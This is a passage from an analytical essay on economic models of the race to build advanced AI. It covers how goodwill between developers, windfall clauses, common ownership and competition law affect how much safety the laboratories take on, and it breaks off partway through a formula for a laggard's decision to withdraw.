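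As in the basic model, teams that know each other's capabilities take more care when they are far apart and cut safety when they are nearly level. In a very decisive race, the harm from close contests is greater than the benefit from uneven ones. When luck matters more, cutting corners does less to improve a team's chances of winning, so even close rivals have less reason to do it. With an enmity of 0.9 and a capability ceiling μ of 1.44, Emery and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness, m, is above about 6. Below that, public information is safer. The blind race is still never riskier than the race with public or private information.

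Luck also means that the same level of goodwill produces more safety. In the blind race between two teams with μ at 0.5, safety rises from 0.25/e to about 0.49/e when m is 5. At an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster falls from 75 to 51 per cent. The teams are completely safe once enmity falls to 0.49, rather than 0.25.

Some of this gain disappears if the loser's AI can also cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues model overall safety as a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's precautions. With equal weights, safety in the same blind race falls by about 0.25, and complete safety requires an enmity of 0.39 or less. Each team takes fewer precautions because it relies partly on the other's. When capabilities are public, the risk can approach its maximum even at low enmity if the race is highly decisive or the loser's precautions count for nearly as much as the winner's.

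At zero enmity, both models allow complete safety. That is encouraging, but the assumptions guarantee much of it. Developers in these models are not impatient and lose nothing by finishing late except the race itself, so without rivalry they have no reason to hurry.

### Racing for something that is not worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of what the paper calls doom. Below a critical market size, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, they expect AGI to make them worse off, but they race anyway. In a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the university's school of public policy, Dziuda explained that if other firms are racing, a firm that stays out will still suffer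 any catastrophe they cause, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

An example with invented numbers illustrates this. A world without AGI is worth 0 points to a firm, being first to a safe AGI is worth 100, a rival's safe AGI is worth L, and doom is worth −200. Hurried development has a 40 per cent chance of ending in doom, however many firms take part. If only one firm were able to develop AGI, it would expect 60 − 80 = −20 points, so it would not start. But if Birch is already racing and L is 0, Ash expects −80 points if it stays out and −50 if it joins with an even chance of winning. Ash therefore joins, and Birch stays in for the same reason. Each expects −50 points, though both would have had 0 if neither had raced.

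If L were 100, joining would gain Ash nothing. In practice L could be lower, because racing is expensive. If taking part lowered Ash's payoff by 6 points, Ash would stay out once L reached 80. Birch would then be racing alone for something it expected to be worth −20, and should stop too. The race could also end without any goodwill, if each firm became convinced that the other had quit. Rivalry and the belief that others will race together keep the race going, and removing either one would be enough to end it.

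*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a more general version of the argument, in which the shared catastrophe cancels out of each competitor's decision and fear of coming second determines the choice. The catastrophe cancels out in the example because the chance of doom is 40 per cent whether or not Ash enters. It would not cancel out if Ash's entry made the race more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that new entrants do make the race more dangerous, because a more fragmented industry shifts resources from safety to speed. A firm that gave enough weight to this extra danger would have a reason to stay out even if it felt no goodwill.

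Models disagree about whether having more competitors makes a race more dangerous. In Polborn's earlier model, where competitors risk crossing an unknown threshold, two competitors are enough to create the danger, and adding more makes all of them less reckless. Merging projects is therefore a less certain remedy than it seemed in the basic model, where it lowered both enmity and the number of teams.

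Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about leading by example. According to UChicago Harris, a firm in their model that convincingly commits to slower, safer development gives its competitors a reason to slow down too. A developer with little enmity should find such a commitment easy to make, since it loses little if a rival gets ahead.

### When nobody wants to stop first

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. Hassabis said he thought he would. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models firms in roughly this position.

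In one model, two firms advance their technology at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. The more advanced technology determines the risk of a disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits. The risk disappears only when both have stopped. A firm that has stopped keeps earning money from what it has built, but a rival that continues may take some of its business.

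Each firm compares how much further work would raise its profits with the risk that the work would destroy them. If another month would permanently raise profits by 4 per cent and has a 3 per cent chance of destroying them, the firm continues. Once the risk is above 4 per cent, it would rather stop, provided that its rival does too. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues beyond the point at which it would stop if it believed its rival's technology would never improve again.

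Problems arise when a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. The first firm to stop loses business until the other follows, so each would rather stop second, and the result is a war of attrition. If the delay is short, both firms still stop eventually, and how much further they go before stopping is roughly proportional to the delay. If the delay is long, they may continue until disaster is certain, even though both would have preferred to stop together.

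Doubts about the rival make this worse. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is moderate, the firms may either stop at once or race forever, depending on what each expects. When it is high, two firms that are willing to stop will almost certainly do so. Faster detection can make things worse, because a firm that can quickly find out whether its rival has stopped is more tempted to wait and see. At moderate levels of trust, this can ruin an agreement that would have survived slower monitoring. Stopping becomes safe again only when detection is very fast.

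Fudenberg and Koh do not vary how much each firm values its rival's profits, but their comparison of rates shows what would change. If the firms share a market of fixed size, the 4 per cent gain from another month of work comes entirely from the rival's customers. A firm that valued its rival's profits as much as its own would gain nothing by continuing, and would stop as soon as there was any risk. If a month of work also enlarged the market by 1 per cent, the firm would continue until the risk passed 1 per cent, because that part of the gain comes from the value of the technology rather than from rivalry.

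Goodwill would also solve most of the trust problem. Two developers with identical aims may race because each thinks the other careless, but in this model the firms are equally careful. Keeping up with a rival that refuses to stop protects a firm's market share but doesn't reduce the danger. A firm that did not mind losing that share could therefore stop first, without waiting for confirmation that its rival would stop too. Real laboratories would find this harder because they often think themselves safer than their rivals.

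### How much of the pressure comes from the prize

Gan quantifies the different reasons for haste in a model of three laboratories, each of which decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A laboratory that reaches AI surpassing the best human experts sooner has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, and a twelve-month lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. Each laboratory also has a business that survives if it loses the prize, but a catastrophe at any of the three destroys everything they all have.

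In Gan's main case, another month of delay reduces the accumulated hazard because slower progress leaves more time for safety research. Each laboratory has a hurdle, the smallest reduction that would persuade it to accept the delay. If all three laboratories had to follow a common rule that maximised their joint profits, the hurdle would be 0.0025, which reflects only impatience. When they race, the hurdle is 0.083, 33 times as high.

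Most of the difference, 0.075, comes from the contest for the prize. Another 0.005 comes from harm to the other laboratories, because a laboratory that causes a catastrophe destroys three businesses but counts only the loss of its own. Shared purpose could remove both parts, but not the impatience.

Gan's model has no variable for enmity, but one is easy to add. The prize is worth three times as much as the business a loser keeps, so losing is worth a quarter as much as winning, and enmity is 0.75. More generally, if enmity is e and winning is worth 1, losing is worth 1 − e, and a laboratory with one chance in three of winning expects 1 − 2e/3. A month's head start raises the chance of winning by 0.075 × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.017, so the proportional gain is 0.017 × e/(1 − 2e/3). Because a laboratory's research adds only a third of the total hazard, the laboratory multiplies this gain by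 three when it sets its hurdle. The contest therefore contributes 0.15e/(3 − 2e) to the hurdle, and Gan's other results show roughly how the laboratories would respond.

| Enmity | Part of the hurdle due to the contest | Whole hurdle | Computing power spent on capabilities (%) | Chance of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.083 | 50 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 0.038 | 0.045 | 8 | 49 |
| 0.25 | 0.015 | 0.023 | under 3.1 | under 33 |
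| 0 | 0 | 0.0075 | 0.33 | 12 |

In this model, lowering enmity between fairly hostile competitors from 0.75 to 0.5 reduces the chance of catastrophe by 26 percentage points. In the blind race between two teams, the same step reduced it by 17 points, and the next step, to 0.25, eliminated the remaining 50. The earlier conclusion that goodwill helps mainly among rivals who already half share a purpose therefore depends on the model. It may hold for a single race that a team can win by being reckless, but it seems less likely to hold for a market where a head start helps without being decisive.

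At an enmity of zero, the laboratories take 55 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe is 12 per cent. Under the common rule, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6 per cent. The difference comes from the harm that each laboratory does to the others' businesses. An agreement to split the prize equally would not remove this harm, because each laboratory would still ignore part of the damage it might cause. Laboratories that counted all of one another's gains and losses as their own would choose the same pace as under the common rule.

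Gan's headline figure is that the contest accounts for 91 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. This comes from removing the contest first, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent. If each laboratory first counts all the hazard its own research adds, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 per cent of the difference. The average over the two orders is 65 per cent. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A laboratory that counts a third of the hazard it creates acts as if every benefit of speed, including a better chance at the prize, were three times as large.

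These shares also depend on how dangerous fast development is. With a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, removing the contest accounts for 69 per cent of the difference if done first, 20 per cent if done second, and 44 per cent on average. If the chance is below about 12 per cent, impatience and disregard for the others would be enough to make laboratories go at full speed even without the contest. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, though these do not assume a rushed final stretch, which should be more dangerous. If the estimates held even for a rushed final stretch, laboratories that did not mind who won the prize would still hurry, and only concern for everything the others stood to lose could slow them.

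A larger problem is that Gan infers the strength of the contest instead of measuring it. Gan assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capabilities, calculates how much of that spending can be explained by impatience and disregard for others, and attributes the rest to the prize. Real laboratories may have other reasons to hurry. They may underestimate the danger, need revenue to satisfy investors, or believe that a less careful rival would otherwise get there first. If so, part of what Gan attributes to the contest would remain even with perfect goodwill. The 91 per cent is better read as an upper limit on what indifference about the prize could achieve under these assumptions than as an estimate of its actual effect.

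One-sided goodwill reduces risk much less in this model than in the blind race, where a single indifferent team halved the chance of disaster. If one of Gan's three laboratories slows to the common pace, the other two cut their spending on capabilities only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the improvement that would follow if all three slowed. The risk remains high because two laboratories are still competing and either can cause the catastrophe.

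Extra safety research reduces risk less than hoped, for a reason similar to the one Stafford and colleagues describe. If every laboratory raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, racing laboratories would respond by using 75 per cent for capabilities. The chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if the laboratories also followed a common rule on speed.

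### A race between people

The models assume that developers respond to incentives in a calculating way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people play such a race for money. They recruited 471 people online between June 2024 and July 2025, of whom 340 finished. The others failed a comprehension test, ran out of time or dropped out. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

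Each player ran a company competing with one other. In each round, a player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps. Each earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split them. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

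Players who cared only about their combined earnings would have chosen Safe in the groups where the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 118 units between them. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 122 units if the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 54 if it was 60 and 14 if it was 90. A selfish player, however, had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe even in the riskier groups. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice was enough to win, and at a maximum risk of 60 per cent it raised a player's expected earnings from 59 units to about 103.

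From the second round onwards, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group and 56 per cent of the time in each of the other two. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that people would be safer at 90 than at 60 per cent, but the difference was negligible (0.03 standard deviations). Players in the 10 per cent group, which was added later, were less safe than those in the other two groups by about a third of a standard deviation, which was barely statistically significant. The researchers had also predicted that players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, would affect how often they chose Unsafe, but found no sign of this.

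The opponent's previous choice mattered more. For a player who had chosen Safe in the previous round and was in an average position, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in that round. This fits the models in which each developer cuts safety because it expects its rival to do so.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han report that players who fell behind chose Unsafe more often. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by 34 per cent in one version of their full analysis and by 27 per cent in the other. The first result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) and the second was not significant (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, by contrast, those further ahead were more likely to choose it again.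 The researchers looked for these effects only after their original predictions had failed, and they present them as exploratory. The result for players who fell behind agrees with the frustrated laggard of Stafford and colleagues, but it would be unwise to rely on it until it is replicated.

The experiment's main limitation for the question of shared purpose is that every pair faced the same competition. No group had a smaller prize for winning, a share in the rival's earnings or any reason to care about the other player, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe behaviour came from wanting to win. Some of it probably came from the round payoffs instead, since Unsafe earned players 1.4 units more than Safe in every round, whatever the opponent did.

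A version that split the prize equally, whoever won, would separate the two. At a maximum risk of 60 per cent, a player who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds against a Safe rival would then gain 1.4 units but lose about 4 in expectation, so even a selfish player should stay safe. At 10 per cent, the expected loss would be less than 1 unit, so the player should still choose Unsafe. As in Gan's model, removing the contest would make little difference where the risk was low.

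Some indirect evidence suggests that people would take fewer risks if the prize were shared more evenly. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier tournament experiments in which people often took greater risks when more of the reward went to the winner. Those experiments changed the payoffs but not the relationship between the players, so they bear on a shared stake more than on shared values. Making players feel part of the same group might work less well than splitting the prize, because people can like a rival and still enjoy beating them. Either result would also need to be applied to AI companies with care, because in this game a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, the players were strangers who met once, and the prize was £2.

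## Giving competitors a stake in each other's success

A contract or shareholding that pays the losing developer can partly replace shared values, and companies can sign a contract faster than they can change what they want. Bostrom suggested that developers hold one another's stock. Later writers proposed that each developer promise to give away much of the prize if it wins, and Bova and colleagues worked out how such a promise would affect safety.

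### The windfall clause

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause in 2020, mainly to spread the gains from AI more fairly. A company that signs one promises to donate a set share of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. Bova and colleagues added the clause to the basic race model and found, to their surprise, that it could also make the race much safer.

Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner gives away. A firm may think that the causes will use the money less well than it would, so the model includes a donation enmity, d. This is 0 if the firm values donated money as much as its own winnings, and 1 if donated money is worth nothing to it, which is also the value of a disaster in the model.

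A firm that wins safely keeps 1 − τ and values its donations at τ(1 − d), which adds up to 1 − τd. A firm that loses also values the donations at τ(1 − d), and values what the winner keeps at (1 − τ)(1 − e), where e is enmity as before. The gap between winning and losing therefore shrinks from e to (1 − τ)e. The gap between winning and disaster shrinks too, from 1 to 1 − τd. Effective enmity is the ratio of the two gaps:

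e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

If firms think the donations are worthless (d = 1), the fraction is 1 and the pledge has no effect, because firms have less to gain by winning but also less to lose in a disaster.

Suppose that Ash leads Birch by 0.2 in capability, both know it, and enmity is 1. Without a clause, Ash can raise its safety level only to 0.2 before Birch would rather overtake, so Ash expects a payoff of 0.20 and Birch expects nothing. If both have pledged 80 per cent of the prize to causes with a donation enmity of 0.5, each values the donations at half their amount. A safe win by Ash is then worth 0.6 to Ash (0.2 that it keeps and 0.4 from the donations) and 0.4 to Birch. Effective enmity falls to one third, so Ash can raise its safety level to 0.6. Ash then expects 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and Birch expects 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Both gain, even though the winner gives away most of the prize.

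A larger pledge would suit them even better. With a pledge of about 89 per cent, Ash can be completely safe, and the two firms expect 0.56 and 0.44. Giving away more adds no safety and costs Ash money, so at 100 per cent each firm expects 0.50. Bova and colleagues find more generally that whenever a leader that knows its lead would accept some clause, it prefers the smallest pledge that makes the race completely safe.

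The effect of a pledge depends on what the firms know about one another. With the same 80 per cent pledge and two firms with capabilities of up to 0.5, the average chance of disaster falls from 83 to 52 per cent if capabilities are public, and from 75 to 25 per cent if the race is blind. If capabilities are private, so that each firm knows only its own, the chance falls only from 83 to 75 per cent, because even nearly indifferent firms are reckless in that race. Bova and colleagues write that their results hold for other kinds of information unless they say otherwise, but under private information complete safety requires a pledge of exactly 100 per cent, and even then the firms must expect one another to be safe.

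### Which firms would sign

A firm should sign if it expects to do better with the clause than without it. Suppose firms decide before they know who is ahead, and the clause commits them to give away the entire prize. The winner will then be completely safe, and every firm's expected payoff is 1 − d. The table gives the highest donation enmity at which firms would still sign, calculated from the formula of Bova and colleagues for a race with public information and capabilities of up to 0.5.

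| Enmity between firms | Two firms | Five firms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.43 |

Two bitter enemies would donate the whole prize even to causes they thought almost as bad as a disaster, because they expect so little from a race that has only a one-in-six chance of ending safely and that each has only an even chance of winning. At an enmity of 0.25, two firms would accept causes that they like less than they like each other. The firms are then donating only for the sake of safety, and they will donate more when the race is more dangerous. Bova and colleagues advise policymakers against making a race more dangerous to get firms to sign an agreement, since the negotiations might fail and leave everyone worse off.

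A leader that already knows its lead is harder to persuade. If its lead is at least as large as the laggard's enmity, it can be completely safe without a clause, and agreeing to one would only cost it money. If its lead is smaller, a modest pledge may still leave it worse off. Suppose Ash leads by 0.2 again, but donation enmity is 0.7. A pledge of 50 per cent raises Ash's safety only to 0.26 and lowers its payoff from 0.20 to 0.17. A pledge of 93 per cent makes Ash completely safe and raises its payoff to 0.35. If negotiators started with small pledges and worked upwards, Ash might leave the talks before they reached one that benefited it.

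The gains also depend on Birch's signature. In the original example, if only Ash pledged 80 per cent, Birch could still keep the whole prize by overtaking. Ash could raise its safety only to 0.33 and would expect a payoff of 0.20, the same as without a clause. If Ash valued the causes any less, signing would leave it worse off. If only Birch signed, safety would not change, because Birch's pledge pays out only if Birch wins. Neither firm therefore has a reason to sign first. Bova and colleagues solve this by making the clause take effect only when every competitor has signed, so a firm risks nothing by signing early. But any competitor can then block the clause, including a firm that is confident of winning or one that answers to a hostile government.

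### Whether the winner would pay

Once Ash has won safely, the pledge can no longer make the race safer, and breaking it would raise the value of the win to Ash from 0.6 to 1. The winner might also be powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge. Their evidence that pledges are credible applies earlier, when firms have learned who is ahead but the race is still on. They conclude that firms would have no incentive to leave then. That is a little too strong, because by their own analysis a leader far enough ahead to be completely safe would be better off without the pledge. In the two-team race at an enmity of 0.25, one leader in four is that far ahead.

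Doubt about payment weakens the clause from the start. If both firms think the winner has only an even chance of paying, they treat a pledge of 80 per cent as one of 40 per cent. Ash's safety then falls from 0.6 to 0.27. Ash would choose 0.2 with no clause, so the doubt removes more than four fifths of the clause's benefit.

O'Keefe and colleagues described windfall profits as a remote possibility, so a firm that signed a windfall clause early could promise to give most of them away without losing much expected revenue. That low expected cost is harder to believe for a company such as Anthropic, which was worth $1.5 trillion at the price of its first public share sale, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Investors who pay that much are probably counting on some of the profits that the clause would give away.

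### When rivals have the same owners

If Ash and Birch own shares in each other, the loser has a legal claim on the winner's profits without needing a promise to donate them, although a winner powerful enough to ignore a pledge might ignore its shareholders too. A common investor could also link the two companies. An investor who owns part of both wants their combined profits to be high, and may press each company to consider the other's profits.

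Economists measure the effect with a number that Francis Edgeworth introduced in 1881 to describe how much one person cares about another, and called the coefficient of effective sympathy. For firms, it is the weight κ that Ash's managers give to a dollar of Birch's profit compared with a dollar of Ash's own. The usual formula assumes that managers serve each owner in proportion to that owner's influence:

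κ = Σ(influence over Ash × share of Birch) / Σ(influence over Ash × share of Ash),

where both sums run over all of Ash's owners.

Suppose an investor owns 20 per cent of each firm, each firm's own founder holds the other 80 per cent, and influence matches ownership. Then κ is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.64), or about 0.06, and the managers almost ignore the other firm. If 80 shareholders with 1 per cent each replaced Ash's founder, Ash's κ would rise to 0.83, because the formula gives small holders much less weight than the investor. If the investor's shares carried no influence, κ would be zero no matter how many it held.

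In a race where the winner takes everything, a win by Birch is worth κ to Ash, so enmity is 1 − κ. If losers would keep some business even without common ownership, and enmity starts at e, common ownership lowers it to e(1 − κ)/(1 + κ(1 − e)). Gan's model of three laboratories implies an enmity of 0.75, which a κ of 0.5 would lower to 0.33.

Unlike sharing the prize, common ownership can also lead each laboratory's managers to count in full the damage that a catastrophe would do to the other two businesses, because they would serve the owners of all three.

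### What shared investors did to lagging drug projects

The best evidence that common owners can stop a race comes from drug development. In *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency* (2019), Li, Liu and Taylor studied American drug start-ups and the venture capital firms that fund them. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, their sample covered 1,045 drug projects in Phase I, the first stage of human trials, at 481 start-ups with 764 investors. The researchers found that 39 per cent of the start-ups shared an investor with a close competitor.

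Li and colleagues studied what a start-up did after a competitor made progress on a closely related drug. If the two had an investor in common, the start-up that had fallen behind was less likely to advance its own project and less likely to obtain more venture funding. Common investors also steered such start-ups towards drugs that did not overlap with the competitor's, and some survived by changing direction in this way.

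Knowledge at Wharton describes a case from 2012, when the venture capital firm NEA had invested in both Intarcia and Rhythm Pharmaceuticals, which were running Phase I trials of obesity drugs. By December, Rhythm had moved to Phase II. NEA then stopped funding Intarcia, which abandoned its obesity drug and concentrated on diabetes. Other investors often do not replace the money when a common investor leaves, so one owner's decision can end a project.

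Li and colleagues described the effect in an early abstract as limited to certain circumstances, such as markets with few competitors and investors with large stakes. It was stronger where research was expensive, which suggests that investors wanted to avoid paying for the same work twice. It was also stronger where competition was already weak, which suggests that they wanted market power for the surviving drug as well. Drug categories with more common ownership produced more approved drugs per dollar of venture funding, but Li and colleagues do not claim that common ownership caused the difference.

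An investor in competing start-ups may favour one it funded later, or one that is behind. The economist Mario Leccese found that start-ups whose investor had already backed a competitor raised more capital than start-ups that shared no investor with a competitor. The start-up funded first tended to suffer, unless both investments came in the same year. A common owner may therefore strengthen a new entrant as well as stop a start-up that has fallen behind.

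For AI, the drug study supports the idea that an owner with a stake in two competitors will sometimes remove one from the race. It offers no evidence that the remaining competitor becomes more careful, because regulators require safety trials of a new drug whether or not a rival is close behind. The investor could also stop funding the lagging start-ups even if their managers still wanted to win. That would be harder to do to a leading AI company, which could raise money on the stock market instead, as Anthropic did when it raised $81.3 billion in November 2026.

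### Who owns stakes in the leading AI companies

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia all have stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Google has a large stake in Anthropic and competes with it through its Gemini models. Amazon and Microsoft also develop competing models.

According to Lichtenberg, Amazon held 14.6 per cent of Anthropic after the November share sale and Google held 13.4 per cent. At the offer price, these stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. Amazon also has notes that it can convert into shares. Converting them all would raise its stake to 23.6 per cent, but a cap on its stake prevents this. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the offer price. Google bought about $10 billion of these, and Microsoft, Nvidia and four chip companies bought the other $16 billion. Those six companies' purchases came to just over 1 per cent of Anthropic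 in total, in addition to anything they already held.

OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced investments of $50 billion by Amazon and $30 billion by Nvidia, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. If both pay in full, Amazon will have bought about 6 per cent of OpenAI and Nvidia about 3.5 per cent, before dilution by later investors. Microsoft reported a stake of roughly 27 per cent in October 2025, which later rounds have diluted.

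None of these stakes gives its holder control. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and Amazon has neither a board seat nor a board observer, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters through a special share, while a separate trust elects a majority of the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If influence depends on votes, Amazon's stake in OpenAI gives Anthropic's managers no reason to care about OpenAI's profits.

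The stakes could still affect how hard the investors themselves race. Suppose that Google and Anthropic compete for equal prizes, and that the loser gains only through any shares it holds in the winner. Google's stake in Anthropic lowers Google's enmity from 1 to about 0.87. If Anthropic led by 0.2 in capability, this would let it raise its safety from 0.20 to 0.23 without tempting Google to overtake. For Anthropic to be completely safe, Google would have to own 80 per cent of it. If Google led instead, its stake would not improve safety, because Anthropic would be the one behind and has no comparable stake in Google.

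Besides owning shares in Anthropic, Google keeps a fee when Anthropic sells through its cloud service, as Amazon and Microsoft do with theirs. Sales through the three services made up about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The fees grow with Anthropic's success, so they reduce enmity further. Anthropic has also promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. These payments probably matter less to the race, because Anthropic owes them whether or not it comes first.

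Google probably didn't buy its stake to become less hostile to a rival. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, describes such investments as hedges against the failure of the investors' own AI work, and as a way to counter similar deals by competitors. Whatever its purpose, a stake like this makes losing less painful for the investor. But it also pays for a rival's chips and staff, which may make the race closer.

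### Competition worth keeping

Owners who discourage a reckless race may also discourage competition that benefits the public. Ederer and Pellegrino's *A Tale of Two Networks* models American public companies from 1995 to 2021. In the model, common ownership gives each firm a reason to compete less fiercely, without any agreement between firms. Customers may then pay more, with no gain in safety if the product was never dangerous.

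Common ownership does not necessarily slow research. According to *Innovation: The Bright Side of Common Ownership?*, the effect depends on how one firm's research affects the others. Common owners want less research when a new product would mainly take customers from rivals, but more when rivals can learn from the discovery, because the owners then profit from it at several firms. The paper's data on companies fit this pattern. AI laboratories sell to many of the same customers and also learn from one another's methods, so common ownership could either slow their research or speed it up. Grennan and Lowry (2024), in *How Common Venture Capital Investors Are Reshaping the Startup Landscape*, praise common investors for their potential to speed up technological progress, which is a doubtful benefit if the danger comes from developing AI too quickly.

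A windfall clause is better targeted because it applies only to extremely large profits, so a company that expects ordinary profits has as much reason as before to cut prices and improve its products. That limit also means the clause does little about risks that arise before anyone expects a windfall.

### Owners who cannot or will not steer

Even an owner that wants more caution may be unable to get it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, defends large institutional investors by arguing that there is no evidence that they try to limit competition, or that they could if they wanted to. If the Chamber is right and these investors can't soften competition over prices, they probably can't slow an AI race either.

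Investors can influence a company without votes by attaching conditions to their funding. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of Anthropic's funding to revenue targets. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in instalments as Anthropic reaches set levels of computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit. These conditions reward growth, so they are more likely to hurry a laboratory than to slow it down. But investors could in principle make an instalment depend on the results of a safety test.

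The cloud companies also supply the chips. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they may put their own needs first, or those of competitors they have invested in. A supplier that owned parts of two laboratories could therefore hold back the one that is behind by giving its chips to the leader, much as NEA stopped paying for Intarcia's trials. The supplier would not necessarily favour the more careful laboratory.

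Large, diversified owners have one good reason to want caution, because they have more to lose. Imagine a gamble that would double Anthropic's value if it worked and wipe out both Anthropic and Amazon if it failed. An investor who owned only Anthropic shares would break even at a 50 per cent chance of failure. Amazon would gain about $161 billion from success but lose its entire market value from failure. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* put that value at $2.79 trillion in mid-November, so Amazon should refuse the gamble if the chance of failure were above about 5 per cent. This is an argument for giving such owners some say over safety, but it applies only to disasters large enough to hurt their other property. Harm that fell mainly on the public would not change their calculation.

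### What competition law allows

The law makes it difficult to give common owners that say. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, opened an inquiry into the cloud companies' AI deals while Lina Khan was its chair. Khan said in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators, Lichtenberg reports. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its partnerships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft create conflicts of interest that it may be unable to foresee or prevent.

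The Clayton Act, a 1914 US law, forbids share purchases that may substantially reduce competition. It exempts people who buy shares solely as an investment and do not use them to reduce competition, but an owner that used its shares to persuade a lagging laboratory to stop could lose this protection. The Act also generally prevents one person from sitting on the boards of two large competitors. Cross-holdings are therefore easier to defend in court if the owners do not try to influence each other's decisions, but without that influence the holdings are unlikely to restrain a race.

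Safety is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. A society of professional engineers banned its members from competing on price, claiming that such competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected this defence, refusing to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. A court might reject the same defence from AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing was dangerous.

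Lawmakers have made exceptions to antitrust law for research. A 1984 US law requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research ventures against any harm to competition, and limits the damages registered ventures must pay. A joint venture for safety research would probably be easier to defend than an agreement about when to release a model.

A windfall clause raises a legal question, because a pledge that binds only when every competitor signs looks like an agreement among competitors. A government could avoid that question by taxing extreme AI profits at rate τ instead. The formula for effective enmity would be the same, except that d would measure how little firms value what the government does with the money. No company in the government's jurisdiction could block the tax by refusing to sign, but competitors abroad would still be racing for the whole prize.

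## Leaving the race to help the leader

A developer with a stake in its rival's success loses less by coming second, but it still races to the end. If the loss is small enough, though, it may do better to withdraw, which means to stop competing while it still has some chance of winning, whether or not it helps the leader.

A developer that only pauses intends to return, so the leader still has reason to hurry. In a merger, both developers end up on the winning team and can bargain over who runs it. Sometimes an outsider decides that a competitor will quit, as when the investor NEA stopped funding Intarcia's obesity drug. Some competitors give up because they can't win. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a competitor that learns it is far behind may concede to its opponent, which lowers the risk. A bitter enemy with no hope of winning might do the same, so conceding then isn't evidence of shared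 purpose.

### The laggard's calculation

Suppose that Ash is behind Birch but could still win. Let p be Ash's chance of winning if it stays, a the chance that its AI would be safe, and b the chance that Birch's AI would be safe with Ash in pursuit. If Ash leaves, Birch's chance of building a safe AI becomes b′. The payoffs are as before, so a safe win by Birch is worth 1 − e to Ash. Staying is then worth

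p·a + (1 − p)(1 − e)·b,

and withdrawing is worth

(1 − e)·b′.

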